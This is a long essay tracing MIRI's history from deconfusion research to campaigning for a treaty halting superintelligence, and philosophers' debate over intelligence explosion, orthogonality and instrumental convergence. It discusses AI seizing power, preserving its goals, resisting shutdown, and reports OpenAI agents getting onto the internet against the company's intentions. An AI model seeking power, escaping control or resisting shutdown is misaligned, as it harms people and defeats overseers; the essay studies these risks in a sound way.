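Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the purpose of the research "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He wrote that AI engineers had no use for logical induction or FDT and weren't supposed to. He was excited that someone could now write down a way to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the theories are impractical, but by the same standard logical induction did much better than FDT, whose central idea still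 has no precise meaning.

Soares thought half-finished insights would help few outsiders and take time to explain. He also feared that a better understanding of how to aim an AI might help people build more powerful ones. MIRI could not tell in advance whether a discovery would have this effect. A discovery like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors in a calculation, would be safe to share because it doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory isn't enough by itself to recognize a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it to invent programs that can. MIRI's researchers had also noticed that they shied away from ideas that might be risky to publish, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats.

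He expected the policy to hurt MIRI by making recruitment harder, reducing criticism from other scientists, and giving donors less evidence that its work deserved support. In 2012 Karnofsky had wanted the institute to test itself by achieving something outsiders could recognize, and the new policy made such a test nearly impossible.

Engineers train nearly all modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a network to improve its output. MIRI said the general aim of its private work was a different foundation for AI that people could understand from the start. It began hiring software engineers as well as mathematicians. Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research "to die soon".

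Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought it was moving too slowly to be ready before someone built human-level AI. Some of the staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of it. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He deserves credit for reporting the failure plainly, but because MIRI had kept the details private, outsiders could not help him find out which explanation was right, and anyone who tries something similar may repeat the same mistakes.

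### From pessimism to campaigning

After the failure, MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about other people's approaches. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. On April 1, 2022, he announced in a LessWrong post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail, but that people should still try to improve its odds of survival. He measured dignity by the logarithm of those odds, so raising the chance of survival from one in a thousand to two in a thousand counts for about as much as raising it from a third to a half. Because the post appeared on April Fools' Day, readers were unsure how much of it was a joke, but his pessimism was sincere.

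In June 2022 he gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. He argued that researchers would have to get alignment right on the first critical try, that methods that worked on weak systems would probably fail on powerful ones, and that nobody had a realistic plan.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 then drew public attention to AI. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions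 at a White House press briefing.

In January 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication a higher priority than research. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it did so mainly because it had less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had opened a Senate forum by asking the guests for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but he knew of no plan with better odds.

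This reversed what Soares had written in 2018, that many others were already doing outreach and that MIRI's strength was research. One colleague still argued, in a footnote to Bourgon's post, that research was MIRI's comparative advantage over the longer term. The colleague thought technical arguments backed by experiments, aimed at regulators and decision makers in the AI companies, would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. I think the colleague had a point, because MIRI had no record in politics. But it had little recent success in research either, and Yudkowsky's one article had reached far more people than any of its theorems.

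MIRI chose to be blunt, although some people advised a softer tone. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* argues that only "the full unvarnished message" would move anyone to take such drastic measures. MIRI accepted that some people would stop inviting its staff as a result.

MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity gave up superintelligence forever. But Soares and Yudkowsky think people at their present level of intelligence shouldn't attempt alignment. They would rather find ways to make people smarter, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave the problem to those smarter people. Several commenters on Bourgon's post objected that such technology is decades away, and one pointed out that an enhanced human might also cause a disaster by accident. If the commenters are right about the timing, MIRI's plan requires a very long halt.

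### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2025 book for readers who know nothing about AI. It concludes that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

The argument begins with how companies make AI systems. Engineers write a training program, which sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights. The finished system's behaviour comes from these weights rather than from rules the engineers wrote. The book describes such systems as "grown, not crafted". A programmer can look for the faulty line in an ordinary program and correct it, but nobody can find a trained network's goals and edit them.

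Next, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training won't produce the goals its designers intend. Their main comparison is with evolution, which Soares had already used in 2018, and it resembles Yudkowsky's older example of the taste for sugar. Natural selection never gave people the goal of passing on their genes, only desires that used to have that effect, and people now use birth control. Gradient descent likewise favours whatever behaviour scores well in training. Many different internal goals could produce that behaviour, and they may lead to very different actions once the system has options it never had before.

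A superintelligence with such goals would then have reasons to remove human control, according to the old argument from instrumental convergence. In MIRI's account, it might kill people on purpose, for example to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of using resources that people need. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would win. They compare themselves to someone who plays chess against a much better player and can predict the result but not the moves.

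The last step in the argument is that there is no second try. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but nobody would be left to learn from an accident here. Tests on weaker systems help only if their results carry over to a system that could take control, and nobody can safely check whether they do. The book compares the problem to launching space probes, which engineers can't bring back for repairs, and to running nuclear reactors, where a fault can grow faster than operators can respond.

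In the 2000s Yudkowsky mostly imagined programmers who would write a utility function into an AI and leave something out. His dispute with Hibbard about smiling faces was an exception because it concerned a trained machine that learned the wrong concept. The book treats this kind of failure as the normal case. In its account, companies could not put human values into a machine even if philosophers agreed on a perfect statement of them. The newer argument also depends less on a sudden intelligence explosion. MIRI's researchers still expect AI to speed up AI research, but they treat this as shortening the time available, so Hanson's objections weaken their case less than they did in 2008.

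Hardly anyone disputes the first step, but the second is more open to doubt. The comparison with evolution shows that an optimizing process can produce goals very different from what it selects for. It can't show how different they will be when people choose the training data and correct mistakes as they go, because natural selection had no designer watching the results. The book's near certainty depends on this step and on how much can be learned from weaker systems. Philosophers and AI researchers have since examined both questions.

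### An agreement to stop

The book's website carried *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and MIRI's governance team turned it into a full report in November 2025. A shorter version appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every other country. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would catch up within perhaps a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

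The agreement limits the computation that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much computation as the upper limit would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

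To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues want governments to trace them through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Any collection more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses half of that capacity, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, where runs need approval, and about four years to reach 10²⁴, where they are prohibited. A small group could therefore secretly carry out a run that needed approval, but would find it very hard to finish a prohibited one.

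This protection would weaken if people kept improving their methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After a little more than four years it would have fallen by a factor of 100, since

3⁴·² ≈ 100

and sixteen chips could do in two weeks what now takes them four years. The coalition would therefore also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable. Inspectors would interview researchers, of whom there are probably only thousands or tens of thousands with the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Given the arithmetic, though, a limit on computation alone would not last, so anyone who wants a long halt has to accept some restriction of this kind.

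The coalition would first use diplomacy, export controls and sanctions against a country that refused to comply, and could then use "other means" to disrupt the project. This wording is milder than Yudkowsky's in TIME, but it does not rule out the airstrikes on data centers that he proposed. The halt would end when conditions were safe enough, which might mean that alignment researchers had a record of success over many years and broadly agreed on a method. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, and a government that expected to gain from the halt could argue for continuing it by saying that the researchers did not yet agree.

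They take seriously the danger that a government that tracks chips and researchers could abuse that power. They answer that a company that built an obedient superintelligence would put even more power in the hands of perhaps ten people. This is a good answer for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but for anyone who thinks it is far away, the agreement's risks come long before its benefits.

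Scher and colleagues argue for the proposal without relying on the book's conclusion. They say even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry for far smaller risks. This makes the agreement easier to defend than the book, but a 10% risk is not quite enough by itself to justify a halt. The extra time would also have to lower the risk, and someone who thinks researchers need powerful systems to learn how to align them may doubt that it would.

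### What the other institutes expect

Paul Christiano has argued with Yudkowsky about this for years. He left OpenAI in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, and in 2022 he wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that humanity has to succeed on the first critical try, but he thought Yudkowsky often conflated this with the claim that people can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before then. Christiano expects AI to improve gradually and to do research much as people do, so he thinks researchers will see alignment failures in weaker systems and work out what fixes them. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, through a takeover or otherwise, within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He called these numbers best guesses that changed from day to day.

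Christiano and Yudkowsky did once find a prediction on which they differed. Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. By Bayes' theorem, this should at least double the odds that Yudkowsky, rather than Christiano, is right about how fast AI improves. It is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

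The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, never had a single position. Its researchers studied pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Toby Ord, a philosopher there, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that unaligned AI had a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. He thought people would probably respond to the danger in time, whereas MIRI expects them to fail unless they halt AI development. When FHI closed in April 2024, the community lost its most prominent place inside a university. According to the institute, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and then refused to renew its staff's contracts.

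AI Impacts, which Katja Grace started with help from MIRI, surveys AI researchers about what they expect. Its 2023 survey reached 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the large gap suggests that few of the researchers had a settled opinion. The median chance they gave of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. Scher and colleagues correctly cite the survey as finding that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, but most respondents to that question gave less. Grace wrote an essay in favour of slowing AI in December 2022, before MIRI began its campaign, and another on the weaknesses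 in the usual argument for AI risk.

The AI Futures Project is closer to MIRI on the danger of AI but not on the remedy. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after resigning from OpenAI in 2024. That year he put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. *AI 2027*, the scenario he wrote with Alexander and others, has two endings. In one, the companies race and their AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, a government-backed project slows down for a few months, switches to systems whose reasoning people can read, and aligns them. Yudkowsky and Soares would regard the second ending as wishful thinking, because they don't believe a few months of careful work would be enough.

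| Who | Date of estimate | Danger | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2023 | Extinction the most likely result | Researchers' median was 9 years until AGI, or about 2032 |
| Christiano | 2023 | 22% chance of AI takeover | 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, for AI that could build a structure around the Sun |
| Ord (FHI) | 2020 | 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI | Within 100 years |
| AI Impacts' survey | 2023 | Median of 5% for extinction or something as bad | 50% by 2047 |
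| Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | 2024 and 2025 | 70% chance of catastrophe | Median of 2028 for AGI |

These estimates are about different events, so one can't rank them exactly. MIRI's extinction forecast, for example, assumes that someone builds superintelligence before solving alignment, while Ord's 10% includes the chance that nobody builds it. Timing explains little of the disagreement. Kokotajlo expects AGI earlier than most of MIRI's researchers did, yet still thinks humanity might get through without a long halt. The main disagreement is over how much people can learn from systems that are not yet dangerous. Bourgon told the US Senate that alignment might take several generations of research, whereas Christiano thinks researchers can make a lot of progress with ordinary methods in the time available.

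### MIRI as a campaign

MIRI is still a small organization. In December 2025 its communications team had about seven full-time employees, including Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI planned to spend roughly $8 million in 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. Most of the research money pays for governance work, and MIRI describes its remaining technical alignment research as "a small amount".

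The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, though it cost more to promote than it earned. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists later developments. In April Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online forum on extinction from AI and the need for a treaty. Soares joined a public debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended it by calling for a ban on superintelligence. A workshop at a leading machine learning conference accepted six papers from MIRI's governance team. MIRI also started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction, hoping that people drawn by the news will also engage with its argument.

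MIRI's staff have spoken to a committee of Canada's House of Commons and to scientific advisers of the UN secretary-general. Several members of the US Congress told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and Britain. By then MIRI was publishing memos for policymakers, including one collecting Chinese officials' statements in favour of cooperation and another arguing that AI agents may soon be able to operate without human help.

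It is hard to say how much of this MIRI caused. Sanders (2026) called for a pause that September in *Pause AI Development NOW*, which opens with messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged after more than a thousand of them got onto the internet against the company's intentions. Events like this may have persuaded more politicians than the book did. But MIRI had an argument and a draft treaty ready when politicians went looking for them, which was the purpose of its 2024 strategy. No government has yet agreed to a halt.

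### Whether to work for the companies

Evan Hubinger was a researcher at MIRI in 2020 and now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher there who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger stayed at Anthropic but publicly backed him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

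People who stay usually argue that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so the builders should include people who worry about it. Anthropic's founders gave much the same reason for starting the company. Opponents answer that each leading company pushes the others to move faster, and that safety researchers lend their reputation to a reckless project. MIRI's own estimate slightly supports those who stay, because if an American halt would gain only six months, one company stopping alone would presumably gain even less.

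MIRI counts the companies' safety teams among its allies but rejects their main plan, which is to have AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues object that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. People would also have to trust the systems already, or find a way to get honest work out of systems they didn't trust. Hubinger's team is betting that it can do one or the other.

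Many people distrusted Hubinger's warning because he works at Anthropic. Axios reported that they saw it as either a blunder or a calculated use of fear as marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. Axios rejected both readings because influential figures in AI had held the same view for years. According to MIRI, more than a thousand employees and some chief executives of AI companies also called for a possible slowdown, so people who work at these companies don't necessarily oppose a slowdown.

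In June 2026 Anthropic itself wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, and MIRI told its supporters that this was an excellent time to ask their representatives to support a halt. Anthropic can consistently hold this view while building new models if it thinks a pause is worthwhile only when its rivals stop too. But that leaves it free to keep racing until they do. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both said to be working on more powerful models, even as they paused some training to investigate their agents' unauthorized actions.

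## Philosophers test the argument for AI catastrophe, 2010 to 2026

Academic philosophers paid little attention to the argument behind MIRI's campaign until David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, wrote *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), a long paper about the intelligence explosion. The Singularity Institute had invited him to speak at its 2009 conference. He remarked in the paper that people discussed the idea mainly on internet forums, in popular books and at the institute's workshops. He suspected that its speculative nature put academics off. He called their neglect a shame, because even a small chance of an intelligence explosion would make it worth thinking about.

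Chalmers defined "AI" as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument goes like this:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

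He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He added the condition "absent defeaters" to each line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue. The halt that MIRI wants would be a defeater, so supporters of the halt can accept the whole argument.

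For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers who can plan ahead should manage it too. For the second, he argues that AI will probably come from a method people can extend. Machine learning is such a method because engineers can improve the learning algorithm, whereas getting better at sex doesn't produce more intelligent children.

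The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent designers can build correspondingly more intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs one that is 10% more intelligent, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers gives this halving as an example of how his premise could fail. Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated much the same question in 2008 without settling it.

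The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and was unimpressed. In an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but only by comparison with humans and mice. Chalmers also offers a version that needs no general measure of intelligence. It assumes that some ability, such as programming, helps its owner build systems with more of that ability, and that this ability is linked to others people care about, such as scientific reasoning.

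A symposium on Chalmers's paper drew 26 contributions, and he replied to them. The Australian National University lists 427 citations of the paper and credits it with encouraging philosophers of mind to take the singularity more seriously. So the subject had become respectable, although citations don't show that philosophers accepted the argument. The four lines above establish at most that superintelligence is coming. Concluding that it would be dangerous also requires the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence.

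### Would intelligence explode?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, attacked the third premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that machines may approach human intelligence but doubts that their intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it was hundreds or thousands of times greater than ours. Rapid growth often stops. In 1960, for example, researchers fitted an accelerating curve to the world's population that reached infinity in 2026, but population growth slowed.

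Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort about eighteenfold.

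He also points to bottlenecks. If AI makes nine tenths of a process instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations takes time however clever the designer is, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Chalmers had supported proportionality with the example of Alan Turing, arguing that Turing's somewhat greater ability let him design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

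His criticism of Nick Bostrom is more technical. In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divides the effort that goes into improving an AI by its "recalcitrance", which is how much effort each further improvement takes:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ recalcitrance

Let I be the AI's intelligence, and suppose the AI does all the work on itself, so that effort is proportional to I. With suitable units, there are three simple cases:

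| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | I² | Reaches infinity in a finite time |
| Stays constant | I | Exponential growth |
| Rises as I | 1 | Steady growth, with no explosion |

Bostrom's fastest model assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, falls as intelligence grows. In this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in just under 18. To make the assumption plausible, he supposes that computing capacity has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, so the history of chips suggests that recalcitrance rises.

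This is a serious objection to Bostrom's model, but it is weaker against a slower intelligence explosion. The chip industry kept up its rate of progress for decades by adding researchers and money, and a company with an AI that was good at research could run a million copies of it. Thorstad acknowledges that some models that predict runaway growth already assume that ideas get harder to find. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. His historical examples come from industries that had to hire people, so they may not show what would happen if researchers could be copied.

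Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computation have brought only linear gains in Elo ratings. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers had warned that an argument about growth can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. Thorstad can fairly reply that anyone who predicts an explosion should say what will explode and why it would give a machine power.

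He accepts that people can argue for AI risk without assuming an intelligence explosion, but thinks the case is harder to make. A slower rise gives rivals and governments more time to react. A less powerful AI would have to use hacking, money or weapons to destroy humanity, and even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. If the danger is distant, safety research on today's systems may not apply to later ones. MIRI's work on agents that reason by logic, which the rise of deep learning overtook, is an example.

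### What a machine with random goals would do

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an AI would seek resources and survival whatever its goal. J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher who works on decision theory, argues that the usual case for this is incomplete, because showing that resources are useful doesn't show that an AI will pursue them. Being a billionaire would help him with most of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

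In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the claim mathematically. He imagines a superintelligence that chooses rationally but has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. Its desires give a value to every way the world might go, including its own actions. He proves that for any two options in a single decision, it is equally likely to prefer either, so rationality alone doesn't favour taking over the world over dancing the Macarena, or the reverse.

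But choices that lead to further choices are different. Suppose a machine can have outcome X now, or it can first acquire money and then choose between X, Y and Z. Suppose also that each possible history has a random value, drawn independently from the same distribution. There are four histories: X without money, and X, Y or Z with it. Each is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 75% chance that the machine goes for the money. If the money could buy only one thing, there would be two histories and the chance would be 50%. If the values depended only on the outcome and not on how it came about, money would help in the two thirds of cases where Y or Z is best and make no difference in the rest.

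Besides this bias towards keeping choices open, Gallow finds two others. The first is towards options with more certain results. In one of his illustrations, three options that differ in how much they leave to chance have probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen. The second is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose a machine can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Two of the three possible histories involve keeping its desires, so if the value it places on each history is drawn at random in the same way, it keeps them two thirds of the time.

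None of this amounts to a drive for survival or power. Suppose a machine can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The bias towards having more choices later makes it likely to play. Killing all humans might also leave a machine with fewer choices, since people's actions force decisions on it, and their resistance would make the result less certain. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but doesn't make catastrophe the default outcome.

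The weak point in Gallow's analysis is that it relies on random desires. Nearly all of these desires are sensitive to every detail of the world, so a machine might value two histories very differently because of a single raindrop. People build machines to achieve particular results, and a machine that cares about a result will be indifferent to most other details. Extra resources would rarely be a disadvantage to such a machine if it could get them without effort or delay, but it usually can't. In Gallow's example, an AI that wants only to bring you milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by stopping to develop new technology.

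Gallow adopted the assumption to give Bostrom's argument a fair test. He suspects that a machine trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. If he is right, the mathematics can't establish how dangerous a machine would be, and researchers have to find out what training makes it want, as Gallow recommends.

Others have attacked the claim that an AI would protect its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality requires you to take the means to goals you have, and that once you give up a goal, you are no longer failing to pursue anything you want. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper objected that this was a debate over words, and that a machine could care about something else the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. The objection is a good one,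 because Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people if he could foresee the killings, whether or not taking it would count as irrational.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom needs an account of what it is for an action to "promote" a goal. He examines whether existing accounts, such as raising the probability of achieving the goal, can support Bostrom's conclusions about the danger of AI.

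### Would a superintelligence question its goals?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, think that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and that the orthogonality thesis, which says any level of intelligence can go with any goal, is true if read correctly. But in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they deny that one can combine these claims, because "intelligence" means something different in each. People who expect a superintelligence to escape human control imagine a mind with all our abilities, only greater, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about skill at finding the means to a given end, which Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence.

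They illustrate the problem with an imaginary Go program far better than any that exists. In the standard story, the program works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why it wouldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. A program that considers only moves on the board is no threat. If it can step back far enough to think about its power supply, they argue, it should also be able to think about its goal, as humans do.

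Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that the machine could think about whether killing people is bad, but argues that its present goal is the only standard it has for judging whether another goal is better. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would evaluate a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would lead to more paperclips. Usually it wouldn't, so the machine would keep its goal.

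There are exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the machine switches, and offer to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine would then switch for the sake of paperclips. Häggström adds that this does not seem to work on a machine that follows FDT, which resists blackmail.

He argues that moral reflection would make the machine safe only if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and knowing it would compel the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Yudkowsky had assumed much the same in 1997. Even if all three conditions held, people would be safe only if the true morality favoured keeping them alive. If it required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might replace people with matter arranged to feel more pleasure.

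Häggström replies to the charge that the argument relies on two meanings of intelligence. He argues that a machine could understand human ethics perfectly and use that understanding only as a means to its own goals. But he admits that his reasoning is partly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. Humans don't obviously have one, and a network trained on human writing might not either. Following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, he considers whether an AI's goals would change until they reached one of several stable end points. Designers would then have to make sure that the AI started on a path to a good end point.

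*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, accepts that a superintelligence could have terrible goals but argues that people wrongly infer from this that hostile AI is likely. Müller and Cannon end by saying that they could well be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating. Cannon also asked LessWrong's readers for criticism in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, hoping they would catch mistakes the two had missed.

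### Philosophers who take the risk seriously

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known version of the argument that doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided it into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
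| People can affordably build powerful AI agents | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This leads to the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

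Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. MIRI has to be very confident in the steps, since even someone who gave each one 95% would arrive at only 74%. But dividing an argument into many steps tends to produce a low number, because it is easy to add a moderate doubt at each. Thorstad complains that Carlsmith says too little in defence of the fifth step. Halving that step's probability would halve the result.

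Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers University surveyed the main arguments for catastrophe with Adam Bales and William D'Alessandro. At MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk* (2024) in Australia, he asked how much of the traditional case had survived recent criticism, and concluded that there was "still cause for serious concern". Thorstad spoke against the singularity hypothesis at the same event. Another speaker, Seth Lazar, argued for prioritizing risks from existing AI and its gradual improvements, because people can't cheaply reduce the dangers of a technology they don't yet understand. How much this differs from MIRI's view in practice depends on how far existing AI is from AI that could cause a catastrophe.

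People worried about AI supported some of this work. According to Rutgers, Kirk-Giannini held a fellowship in 2023 at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Gallow says in an early draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* that he wrote the paper as part of the center's philosophy fellowship. The programme therefore supported both a defender of the argument and one of its most careful critics. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a journal article for other philosophers, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025) later reviewed the main approaches to AI safety, including corrigibility, the off-switch problem that MIRI had helped to define.

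The moral philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks many of his colleagues have dismissed the subject for political reasons. He wrote *How political blinders hinder thought* after a philosophy blog discussed the leaked document Anthropic used to shape the character of its model Claude Opus 4.5. In the most popular comment, a reader called the exercise pointless because AIs aren't agents, and told people to stop repeating "tech bro talking points". Chappell answered that we face the question of how to influence an AI's behaviour whether or not it has real intentions, since chatbots can already flatter people or encourage suicide. He added that a risk can be worth insuring against even if it isn't especially likely. This justifies research and precautions, but doesn't by itself justify a measure as costly as a worldwide halt.

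One comment thread is weak evidence of what philosophers in general think. Nobody seems to have published a survey of how likely philosophers think an AI catastrophe is, so nobody can say whether they are more sceptical than AI researchers, whose median answer in 2023 was 5%. The philosophers who write about the subject are a poor sample of the profession because they chose to write about it. Häggström, a mathematician, put the risk in the next hundred years at about 10%.

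### Philosophers and the 2025 book

William MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* soon after it appeared and found it disappointing, although he takes the risk from AI seriously. He thought its comparison of AI training to evolution was weak. He also objected that the book assumed a sudden jump in AI's abilities and treated all misalignment as catastrophic, and he had a low opinion of its proposed ban.

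His point about misalignment is the strongest of these, and Gallow's results support it. A machine's goals can differ from what its makers intended without being strong enough, or of the right kind, to make fighting humanity worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even small differences could matter a lot once a machine has new options. That is a good reason to worry about any difference, but it doesn't show that most would be fatal.

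They have a better answer on sudden jumps. However slowly AI improves, some system will be the first that could take control if it tried. Their argument needs only this jump, from systems that couldn't take control to one that could, and it doesn't require an intelligence explosion. MacAskill's objection still has some force, because a series of slightly weaker systems would give researchers more to learn from than the book allows.

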